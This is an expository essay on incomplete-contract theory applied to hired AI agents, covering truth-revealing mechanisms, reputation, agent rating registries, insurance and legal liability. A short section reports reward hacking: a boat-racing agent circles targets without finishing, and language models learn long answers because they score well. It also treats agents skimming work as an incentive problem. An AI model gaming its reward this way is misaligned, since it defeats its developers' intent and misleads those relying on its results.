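*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) makes the strongest objection to this theory. In the theory's models, the parties can't describe future events but can predict how much they might gain or lose. Maskin and Tirole argue that these predictions are enough to write a good contract. The parties can specify the payoffs now and fill in the physical details later, as long as the rules make it profitable to be truthful about them.

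In the simplest example, nobody knows yet which product a buyer will need, but the right one will be worth v and any other nothing. The contract lets the seller describe a product later. The buyer either accepts it and pays v, or rejects it and pays nothing. The seller does best by offering the right product, although the contract never names it.

It is harder to make the price depend on quality that both parties can see but no court can verify. Moore and Repullo published a procedure for this in 1988. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) explains it with an example in which a good is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. The aim is for the buyer to pay what the good is worth.

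1. The buyer announces the quality. If the announcement is "high", the buyer pays 14 and the procedure ends.
2. If the announcement is "low", the seller can accept it, in which case the buyer pays 10, or challenge it.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and receives an offer to buy the good for 6.
4. If the buyer takes the offer, the seller receives the 6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, a third party keeps both fines, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

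The table gives each side's gain, counting an even chance of getting the good as half its value.

| What happens | Good worth 14: buyer, seller | Good worth 10: buyer, seller |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer announces "high" | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| Buyer announces "low", no challenge | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |
| "Low", challenge, buyer takes the offer | −1, 15 | −5, 15 |
| "Low", challenge, buyer refuses | −2, −2 | −4, −4 |

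A challenged buyer has already paid the fine, so it only compares the offer at 6 with the coin toss. It prefers the offer if the good is worth 14 and the coin toss if the good is worth 10, so its choice reveals the quality. The seller therefore gains by challenging a false "low" and loses by challenging a true one. A buyer that foresees this tells the truth, so nobody pays a fine.

This would solve the hold-up problem for a seller that can raise quality from low to high at a cost of 3, because the seller would receive the whole increase of 4. A smart contract could run the procedure cheaply, since it would only have to record a few messages, move money and make a random draw.

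The procedure resembles an optimistic oracle, since a claim stands unless someone challenges it and a mistaken challenger loses money. But UMA's token holders settle a challenge by voting, and they need to see the evidence first. In Moore and Repullo's procedure, the buyer's own choice reveals the quality, so nobody has to judge it. That would suit confidential work such as the supplier list.

### What the messages cannot reveal

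The procedure works only for facts that both parties know. It can't expose a hidden action, because a client that doesn't know whether the worker skimmed can't truthfully announce it.

Even when both parties know what happened, that isn't always enough to settle payment. Maskin and Tirole imagine a widget that turns out blue if its maker works hard and red if the maker shirks, although nobody cares about the colour. If the parties had foreseen this, they could have agreed to pay only for blue widgets. If they didn't foresee it, no later exchange of messages can establish the colour, because it doesn't affect anyone's choice between offers. They accept that their result therefore doesn't cover the standard hidden-action model, in which pay depends on signals of past effort. In the supplier job, a log that shows 150 downloads is evidence of skimming, but it doesn't change what the list is worth,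 so the parties have to agree to use the log before the work starts.

The offer at 6 tests the buyer only if refusing it risks losing the good. When the work is digital, a client that already has the list will refuse every offer and keep using its copy. The escrow could withhold the list until the procedure ends, but then the client may not know how good the list is.

The parties also have to be unable to renegotiate. When a buyer refuses the offer, the third party collects 18 from the two parties, so both would prefer to cancel the contract and divide the money. If they expect to do that, the fines no longer deter them. In earlier models, Hart and Moore (1988) assume that nobody can prevent this, because a court acts only when one party sues. Maskin and Tirole reply that the contract could award a large penalty to whichever party reveals a side agreement, which would make each afraid to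 sign one. A smart contract could enforce this only if it could check the evidence, such as a signature on the side agreement.

They also propose a solution for parties that dislike risk. A party whose challenge fails pays the other party a fine of random size. With the right odds, the risk cancels out the benefit of receiving the fine, so the recipient has no reason to make a valid challenge fail. The party that pays is still much worse off. This solution is less useful for an operator with thousands of small jobs, which barely notices the risk on one of them, or for an agent with $3 in its wallet, which can't pay a large fine.

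### How slight doubts undermine the procedure

Aghion and colleagues show that truth-telling can break down if the parties are almost, but not completely, certain about the quality. Suppose each party receives a signal of the quality, and the buyer's signal is more reliable. If high and low quality are equally likely and the error parameter in their example is 1 percent, both signals are right about 99 percent of the time. When the seller's signal is "high" and the buyer's is "low", the quality is low 99.5 percent of the time.

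Suppose buyers always report their signals honestly. A seller that saw a high signal but hears "low" will conclude that the buyer saw a low signal and that its own signal was wrong, so it won't challenge. But then a buyer with a high signal can announce "low" and save 4, so honest reporting can't be an equilibrium. Aghion and colleagues prove that even if the parties can randomize, no equilibrium comes close to honest reporting and correct challenges, however small the error.

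With a different pattern of errors, the procedure has an equilibrium in which the buyer always announces "low" and the seller never challenges. The seller doesn't challenge because it expects that the buyer would then refuse the offer, and the seller would have to pay a fine of its own.

Other procedures have the same problem. Aghion and colleagues prove that slight doubts can create a bad equilibrium in any step-by-step procedure whose goal requires the outcome to change even though neither party likes the old outcome any less. Here, buying for 10 is no less attractive to the buyer when the good is worth 14, yet the goal requires a higher price. Contracts that reward quality typically require this kind of change.

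*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, a 2016 Bank of England working paper, argues that these results allow for too many kinds of doubt, because people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else. This objection is reasonable for the equilibrium in which buyers always announce "low", where the buyer has no such advantage. Honest reporting still fails in the first example, where the buyer is already better informed.

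### How people behave when they face the fines

*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018) tested the procedure in a laboratory. Participants failed to tell the truth in a substantial number of cases even when both sides knew exactly what the good was worth, so slight doubts about its value are not the only problem.

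Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines provoke people to retaliate against legitimate challenges. In the table above, a buyer that has lied about a good worth 14 does best to take the offer after a challenge. Retaliating by refusing costs the buyer only 1, but it costs the seller 17, leaving the seller with −2 instead of 15. A fine of 20 would raise the seller's loss to 39, while the buyer's would stay at 1.

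Fear of retaliation can be enough to stop sellers from challenging false announcements. With the original fine, a seller that cares only about its average earnings should challenge a false "low" only if it thinks the buyer is more than about 71 percent likely to take the offer. And if sellers leave more than a fifth of false announcements unchallenged, a buyer that would take the offer profits from lying. Fehr and colleagues used their findings to design a new procedure that achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. The experiments are therefore evidence against this use of fines, but not against every exchange of messages.

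An AI agent that only maximizes its earnings would not give up 1 to punish a seller, so the results on retaliation may not apply to it. But an agent trained on human writing may imitate human resentment, and a seller that can't rule this out has the same reason to stay silent. The problem of slight doubts applies to any agent, because it arises even when both parties reason perfectly.

### Gaps in Polymarket's questions

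In 2025 Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, and people disputed whether one of his outfits counted. Anyone could look at photographs of the outfit, but better evidence would not have settled the dispute because the meaning of "suit" was unclear. The market's creator could have required a matching jacket and trousers, but people might then have disagreed about what counts as a jacket.

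A creator can fill such a gap later by publishing a clarification. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructed the blockchain records of 185,550 Polymarket questions up to 30 November 2025. Creators had issued 1,549 clarifications on 1,350 (0.7 percent) of those questions. That percentage is a poor estimate of how many questions had gaps, since a gap may go unnoticed unless events expose it.

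The table compares the timing of clarifications with the timing of requests for an answer from UMA's oracle. A clarification can count more than once because a disputed question may have several requests.

| When the clarification appeared | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first request | 58 | 3% |
| After a request, before the first proposed answer | 1,426 | 83% |
| After the first proposed answer, before a dispute or the end of the challenge window | 17 | 1% |
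| After a dispute or other reset, before a new proposal | 99 | 6% |
| After the new proposal | 60 | 4% |
| After the oracle had settled the request | 51 | 3% |

The table shows that most clarifications came when people could already have placed bets, and that about 13 percent came after someone had proposed an answer. It does not show that creators usually changed the rules after the event. Nechepurenko could not establish when the events happened, and in newer versions of the system, the request typically exists from the time the question is set up. The median wait for a first proposed answer ranged from about two days to nearly nine, depending on the version.

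The power to clarify is a residual right of control, and its holder can use it to shift money between the parties. A client with this power could wait for the supplier list, then "clarify" that amendments made by email count, and refuse to pay. The parties could prevent this by allowing clarifications only before delivery or by giving the power to someone with no stake in the job. Nechepurenko recommends keeping every version of the rules, recording when each update appeared relative to proposals and disputes, and stating whether updates affect earlier events.

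A right to clarify is also of little use if someone else makes the final decision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe Aghion and Tirole's 1997 distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. Polymarket lacked real authority over its market on the Ukraine mineral deal, where UMA's token holders voted against its clarification.

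### Instructions to an AI as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the theory to training AI systems. A developer often trains an AI with a reward function, a rule that scores what the AI does. Like a contract, the rule covers only what the developer thought of and could express. In one example they cite, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets without finishing the race. They argue that gaps in reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable, so developers should design for them.

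Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot will knock it over. A person hired under the same terms would walk around the vase. The contract doesn't mention vases, but law and custom supply implied terms, and the person expects that breaking the vase would mean paying for it, losing future work or feeling ashamed. They conclude that AI systems need a way to consult such norms. A fixed list wouldn't be enough, because breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment.

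They also apply the idea of selling the worker the whole result of their work. For an AI that labels photographs on a social network, this might mean rewarding it partly for the network's size, revenue and public reputation as well as for accurate labels. An offensive label would then lower its reward even if nobody had written a rule against such labels.

*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to language models. People can't score every possible answer, so developers train a model on a limited set of human preferences. The model may then learn to write long answers because they score well, even when they aren't more helpful.

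A hired AI agent therefore works under two incomplete agreements. One is the client's contract with the operator, and the other is the training and instructions that shape the agent's behaviour. A better contract with the operator doesn't by itself change how the agent handles a case like contract 58. An agent that understood the purpose of the job would list contract 58 with a note about the email, or ask the client what to do.

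### Whether longer contracts would help

AI agents can draft and read long contracts at very low cost, which addresses one cause of incompleteness. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that an event will cause a $10 loss on a job. A term that prevents the loss saves 1 cent on average, which justifies a tenth of a cent of computing but not $3 of a lawyer's time. Cheap drafting helps most with unusual jobs, because standard jobs can share the lawyer's fee. If 10,000 contracts use the same $3 term, it costs only 0.03 cents per job.

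A term costs money to enforce as well as to write, because someone has to decide whether it applies. If three jurors charge $12 to interpret a term that protects $10, the term isn't worth enforcing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that drafters sometimes leave terms out because a more complex contract can lead to more disputes and court errors. A long contract can also give false confidence. In CT-Bench, players relied on their natural-language contracts and stopped making the further deals they needed.

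Using a model to draft the contract helps less with unforeseen events. A model can list hundreds of things that might go wrong, including many that a hurried person would miss, but it can't show that the list is complete. If both sides use the same model, they may also overlook the same events. They can renegotiate when something unexpected happens, but that brings back the hold-up problem if one side has already invested.

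A party may also prefer to leave a known gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research on people who avoid proposing a term because the proposal would reveal private information. An operator that knows its agent misreads scanned pages may tell its drafting agent not to suggest a term about them, even though the drafting agent could easily write one.

Making a contract longer doesn't by itself help when nobody can prove the relevant facts. The client could replace "the list is complete" with 50 pages defining renewals, notice periods and amendments, and that would settle the dispute over contract 58. But if the enforcer can't see the supplier contracts, it still can't tell whether contract 117 belongs on the list.

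## Reputation, insurance and law when verification fails

A client that finds contract 117 missing from its list may be unable to prove the omission to a smart contract, but it can still stop hiring the worker. If the worker expects to earn enough from later jobs, that threat makes careful reading worthwhile. Economists call this a relational contract, an informal agreement that both sides keep because future dealings are worth more to them than the gain from cheating once.

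Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, explain that an informal agreement can depend on results that only the parties observe, or that would cost too much to specify in advance. Even long formal contracts rely on informal agreements. They mention a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and its workers' union that relied on them to cover important gaps. No outsider can enforce these agreements, so they hold only if each party would lose more in future business than it would gain by breaking its promise.

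### When future business deters skimming

Suppose the client orders another list after each job unless it has discovered skimming. An honest worker earns $6 per job, and skimming saves $4 more. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar that the worker would earn on the next job. It is below 1 because the next job may never come and because people prefer money sooner. If the client always discovers skimming before the next order, honest work is at least as good as skimming when:

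4 ≤ 6δ/(1 − δ)

The left side is the gain from skimming once, and the right side is the present value of the later profits the worker would lose. The condition holds if δ is at least 0.4, so a 40 percent chance of another job each time is enough to deter a patient worker from skimming.

The threat is weaker if the client misses most skimming. If it discovers only a quarter of skimmed lists, δ must be at least 0.73, or 0.8 if it also wrongly drops 5 percent of honest workers after each job. Always hiring the cheapest worker weakens the threat too, because workers who make little per job lose little when they are dropped. When competition cuts the price to $4.50, an honest worker makes only 50 cents per job, and δ must be at least 0.89 even if the client discovers all skimming.

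The client may also break its promise. If it values each list at $15, it gains $5 per job by paying, but it could save $10 by keeping a list without paying. It will pay only if its own δ is at least 2/3. Baker and colleagues show that this temptation depends on who owns the work. If the client already owns it, the client can withhold a promised bonus and still use the work. Otherwise, it has to buy the work. But a worker that owns its output may spend effort making it attractive to other buyers, just to bargain for a better price. That risk is small for the supplier list because hardly anyone else wants it, so the worker can keep it until the client pays.

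Weak evidence makes promises harder to keep. Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) shows that the future value of the relationship to both parties together limits how much voluntary bonuses can vary with performance. A less reliable test requires a larger bonus, and therefore a more valuable relationship. Baker and colleagues find that a good alternative can make a relational contract impossible, because a party that breaks its promise can fall back on that alternative. A marketplace where clients and workers can replace each other in seconds may have this effect.

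For AI agents, the relationship is between their operators, who can keep the records and will bear the loss of a customer. Models told to maximize their own points can also respond to repeated interaction, as they did in *CoopEval*.

### How cheap identities weaken reputation

Many clients need a list only once. Reputation can still deter skimming if other clients learn about it, but only if the worker can't return under a new name. If the worker can get a new name for free and earn the same $10 under it, it loses no future business by skimming, however many jobs it expects.

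Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem among strangers on the internet and found that a lot of cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from players with good reputations. In the supplier job, clients could pay a worker with a new name $4 for its first list, which only covers the cost of reading, and $10 for each list after that. A worker that abandons its name then has to do another job without profit. If clients discover all skimming, both newcomers and established workers do best to read carefully when δ is at least 2/3. When nobody can change names, the threshold is 0.4.

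Honest newcomers are at a disadvantage because clients can't distinguish them from cheats returning under new identities. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than the one that puts newcomers at this disadvantage. Their proof covers large populations in which players meet at random, can change identities, stay for a limited time and sometimes make mistakes.

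Lecture slides on the paper, *Cheap Pseudonyms*, list paying for identifiers and committing to a single identifier among the remedies. A $5 fee for each new name would deter skimming in the supplier job if δ were 0.8. It would also keep out honest operators that expected to earn less than $5 in total. Commitments avoid the fee, but someone has to ensure that each operator gets only one identity, however many copies of its agent it runs.

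### What agents' ratings contain

Ratings may reveal little when identities are easy to create, as the ERC-8004 registries already in use show. Xiong and colleagues collected about 155,000 ratings from three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Of the 173,473 registered agents, only 3 to 15 percent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service. The standard also includes a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but they found no working version on these blockchains.

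| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings without proof of payment or a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged because their wallets shared a first funder | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without ratings after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A shared funder doesn't prove that one operator controls the wallets, since an employer or an exchange can fund wallets for people who act independently. But Xiong and colleagues found large groups of linked reviewers giving the same scores and labels to many agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. During the study, only 6.2 percent of reviewers on Base made the type of transfer that x402 uses for USDC payments.

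The scores are also hard to compare. Some clients rate agents from 0 to 5, others from 0 to 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in the same field. The registry accepts almost any number and summarizes the ratings as a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, but a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

On Base, a single reviewer rated the same agent as many as 1,181 times. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating, limiting each reviewer's influence and requiring evidence of a real transaction. They also suggest that reviewers put up more money for more influential ratings and lose it if someone successfully disputes the rating.

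In October 2026, *SoK* checked the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum and found no task number in 219 feedback documents. Those documents concerned only 12 agents, and one reviewer had written 645 of the 980 feedback records. This is a small sample of early registrations, but the registry's design allows the same omission elsewhere. In a local test, the registry accepted seven records with missing or inconsistent links, as well as the one with correct links.

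Even a rating from a genuine, paying client reflects only what the client noticed. If the client never discovers that contract 117 is missing, it will probably rate the worker highly.

### Collateral and insurance

A client could also buy protection against a bad result. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, which adds an insurer, called the underwriter, to transactions between clients and agents. The specification and code are public, but the evidence for the standard comes from a simulation.

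When the client risks only the fee, as with the supplier list, the standard relies on escrow. It uses insurance when the agent must handle the client's money before anyone can check the result. In the paper's example, a client wants an agent to exchange 10 US dollars for Canadian dollars.

| Who pays or promises | Amount | If a covered failure occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Client's fee, in escrow | $2.00 | Returns to the client |
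| Client's premium | $0.20 | Stays with the insurer |
| Worker's collateral | $1.00 | The worker can lose it, which reduces the insurer's cost |
| Insurer's promise | Up to the policy limit | Covers the client's loss |

An evaluator compares the bank's receipt with the agreement and decides whether the exchange succeeded. That decision determines who gets the fee, what happens to the collateral and whether the client can make an insurance claim. If the client won't pay the premium or the worker won't post collateral, a person can choose to go ahead without insurance.

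Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15 percent. They chose the numbers to test the mechanism, not to match real failure rates. When the insurer estimated risks perfectly and charged only its expected payout, clients chose insurance for 44.6 percent of jobs, and their average losses fell by 61 percent. When the insurer charged twice that, clients chose insurance for only 12.6 percent of jobs, and losses fell by 24 percent.

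The insurer lost 1,412 dollars at the lower premium but made 3,419 when it charged 10 percent more. Hua and colleagues conclude that the lower premium was too small to cover large losses. Under the simulation's rules, though, that premium equals the average payout, so the loss was probably bad luck in one run. An insurer would need reserves to survive such losses and a margin to pay its costs.

Poor risk estimates did much more damage. An insurer that failed to recognize any risk charged nothing for cover, attracted clients for 82 percent of jobs and lost 67,483 dollars. Demanding collateral reduced failures by 12 to 23 percent across the range of premiums, but only because some workers refused and their jobs did not go ahead. Most of those jobs would probably have succeeded.

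The simulation also revealed the true result of every completed job. No client made a false claim, and no evaluator made a mistake.

### Why an insurer needs the client's evidence

An insurer has to know how often an agent fails in order to set the premium, and whether it failed this time in order to pay a claim. Hua and colleagues expect estimating risk to be harder than building the payment system. They also point out that some harms, such as a biased answer or a loss of privacy, have no agreed price.

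Fraud is easy if the insurer takes the parties' word for what happened. In the currency example, one operator could secretly control both the client and the worker. The worker would keep the $10, the client would claim the exchange had failed, and the insurer would reimburse the client. After losing the premium and the collateral, the operator would be $8.80 ahead. The insurer therefore needs independent evidence of the failure and of who controls each party.

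Insurance could help honest workers that can't afford a large bond. In an earlier version of the supplier job, the client inspected 1 percent of jobs and wrongly accused a tenth of the honest workers it inspected, so the bond had to be about $439. An insurer that covered this bond would pay out an average of 44 cents per job for an honest worker and $4.39 for a skimmer. If the insurer couldn't tell them apart, it would have to charge everyone the same premium. Once skimmers made up more than about 14 percent of its customers, that premium would exceed an honest worker's $1 profit, and honest workers would leave.

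Insurance would also weaken the worker's reason to be honest. A fully insured worker that skims saves $4 and risks only a 1 percent chance of losing its $5 pay, an expected loss of 5 cents. The insurer could make the worker bear part of the loss, raise its premium after a claim or inspect its work. To inspect the supplier job properly, the insurer would need the same contracts, list and file server log that the client's own evaluator would need.

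An insurer can learn more than a one-time client by sampling thousands of jobs from the same operator, and it can afford to investigate suspicious patterns. It can also require the operator's legal name, which makes it harder for the operator to escape a bad record by starting again under a new name.

### Who is liable for an agent's breach

If a bond or an insurance policy doesn't cover the loss, the client may be able to sue someone, but not the agent, because it has no legal status. Under US law, a user, developer, platform operator or other legal party must bear responsibility, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law.

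An agent can still commit its operator to a deal. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which recognizes contracts formed by electronic agents, even if no person reviewed the terms. In the supplier job, the client would therefore normally first seek compensation from the company that offered the worker's services. That company might have a claim against the model's developer, depending on the contract between them.

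A tribunal in British Columbia reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including 125 in tribunal fees. The case concerned misleading information given to a consumer, so it does not settle how courts would treat a contract negotiated between two agents.

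### What a court can do, and for which jobs

A smart contract can only apply its program to the information it receives and the money it holds. A court can order the operator to produce its logs and can question the people who set up the agent. It can decide who should get the money in the case of contract 58, which changed an hour before delivery. If a missed renewal costs the client $5,000, a court can award more than the $10 in escrow and order the operator's other assets seized.

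All this is slow and expensive compared with a program that releases payment within seconds at a cost of a few cents. The decision in *Moffatt* came about 15 months after the customer booked the flight. A claimant may also be unable to collect from an operator that is anonymous, bankrupt or abroad.

Suppose a small claim costs the client $500 in fees and staff time, and has a 60 percent chance of winning and collecting. Suing is then worth it only if the client is owed more than about $833. If lawyers raise the cost to $20,000, the client must be owed more than about $33,000. No one would sue over one $10 list, but a client might sue over a costly missed renewal, or over hundreds of skimmed lists from the same operator. Two companies that expect to trade often could sign one agreement covering all their agents' jobs, so that a court could hear these claims together.

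That agreement could also provide for arbitration, in which the parties choose a private decision-maker in advance. The arbitrator can be an expert and can keep the supplier contracts confidential, and courts in most countries will enforce the decision under the 1958 New York Convention. Human arbitrators are still too expensive for small jobs, since a single hour at $300 would cost 30 times the price of the supplier list.

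Circle, which issues USDC, hopes to reduce this cost. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* reports on an interview published on 17 October 2026, in which Jeremy Allaire described a project for the company's Arc blockchain. AI and human jurors or arbitrators would review disputed work together and decide whether to release payment. Allaire also mentioned staking, which Kleros already uses for its juries, but he did not present the service as available. Circle already offers wallets with spending limits and a marketplace for paid services, which it launched in May.

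A system that combines AI and human review could be cheap enough for small jobs. If an AI review cost 20 cents and one dispute in ten also needed 20 minutes from a person paid $12 an hour, the average dispute would cost 60 cents. The AI reviewers would still make some of the same errors, and people would catch these only through appeals or random checks. A ruling could release or return the money in escrow. To collect anything more, the winner would need a court to enforce the ruling against a person or company that had agreed to be bound by it.
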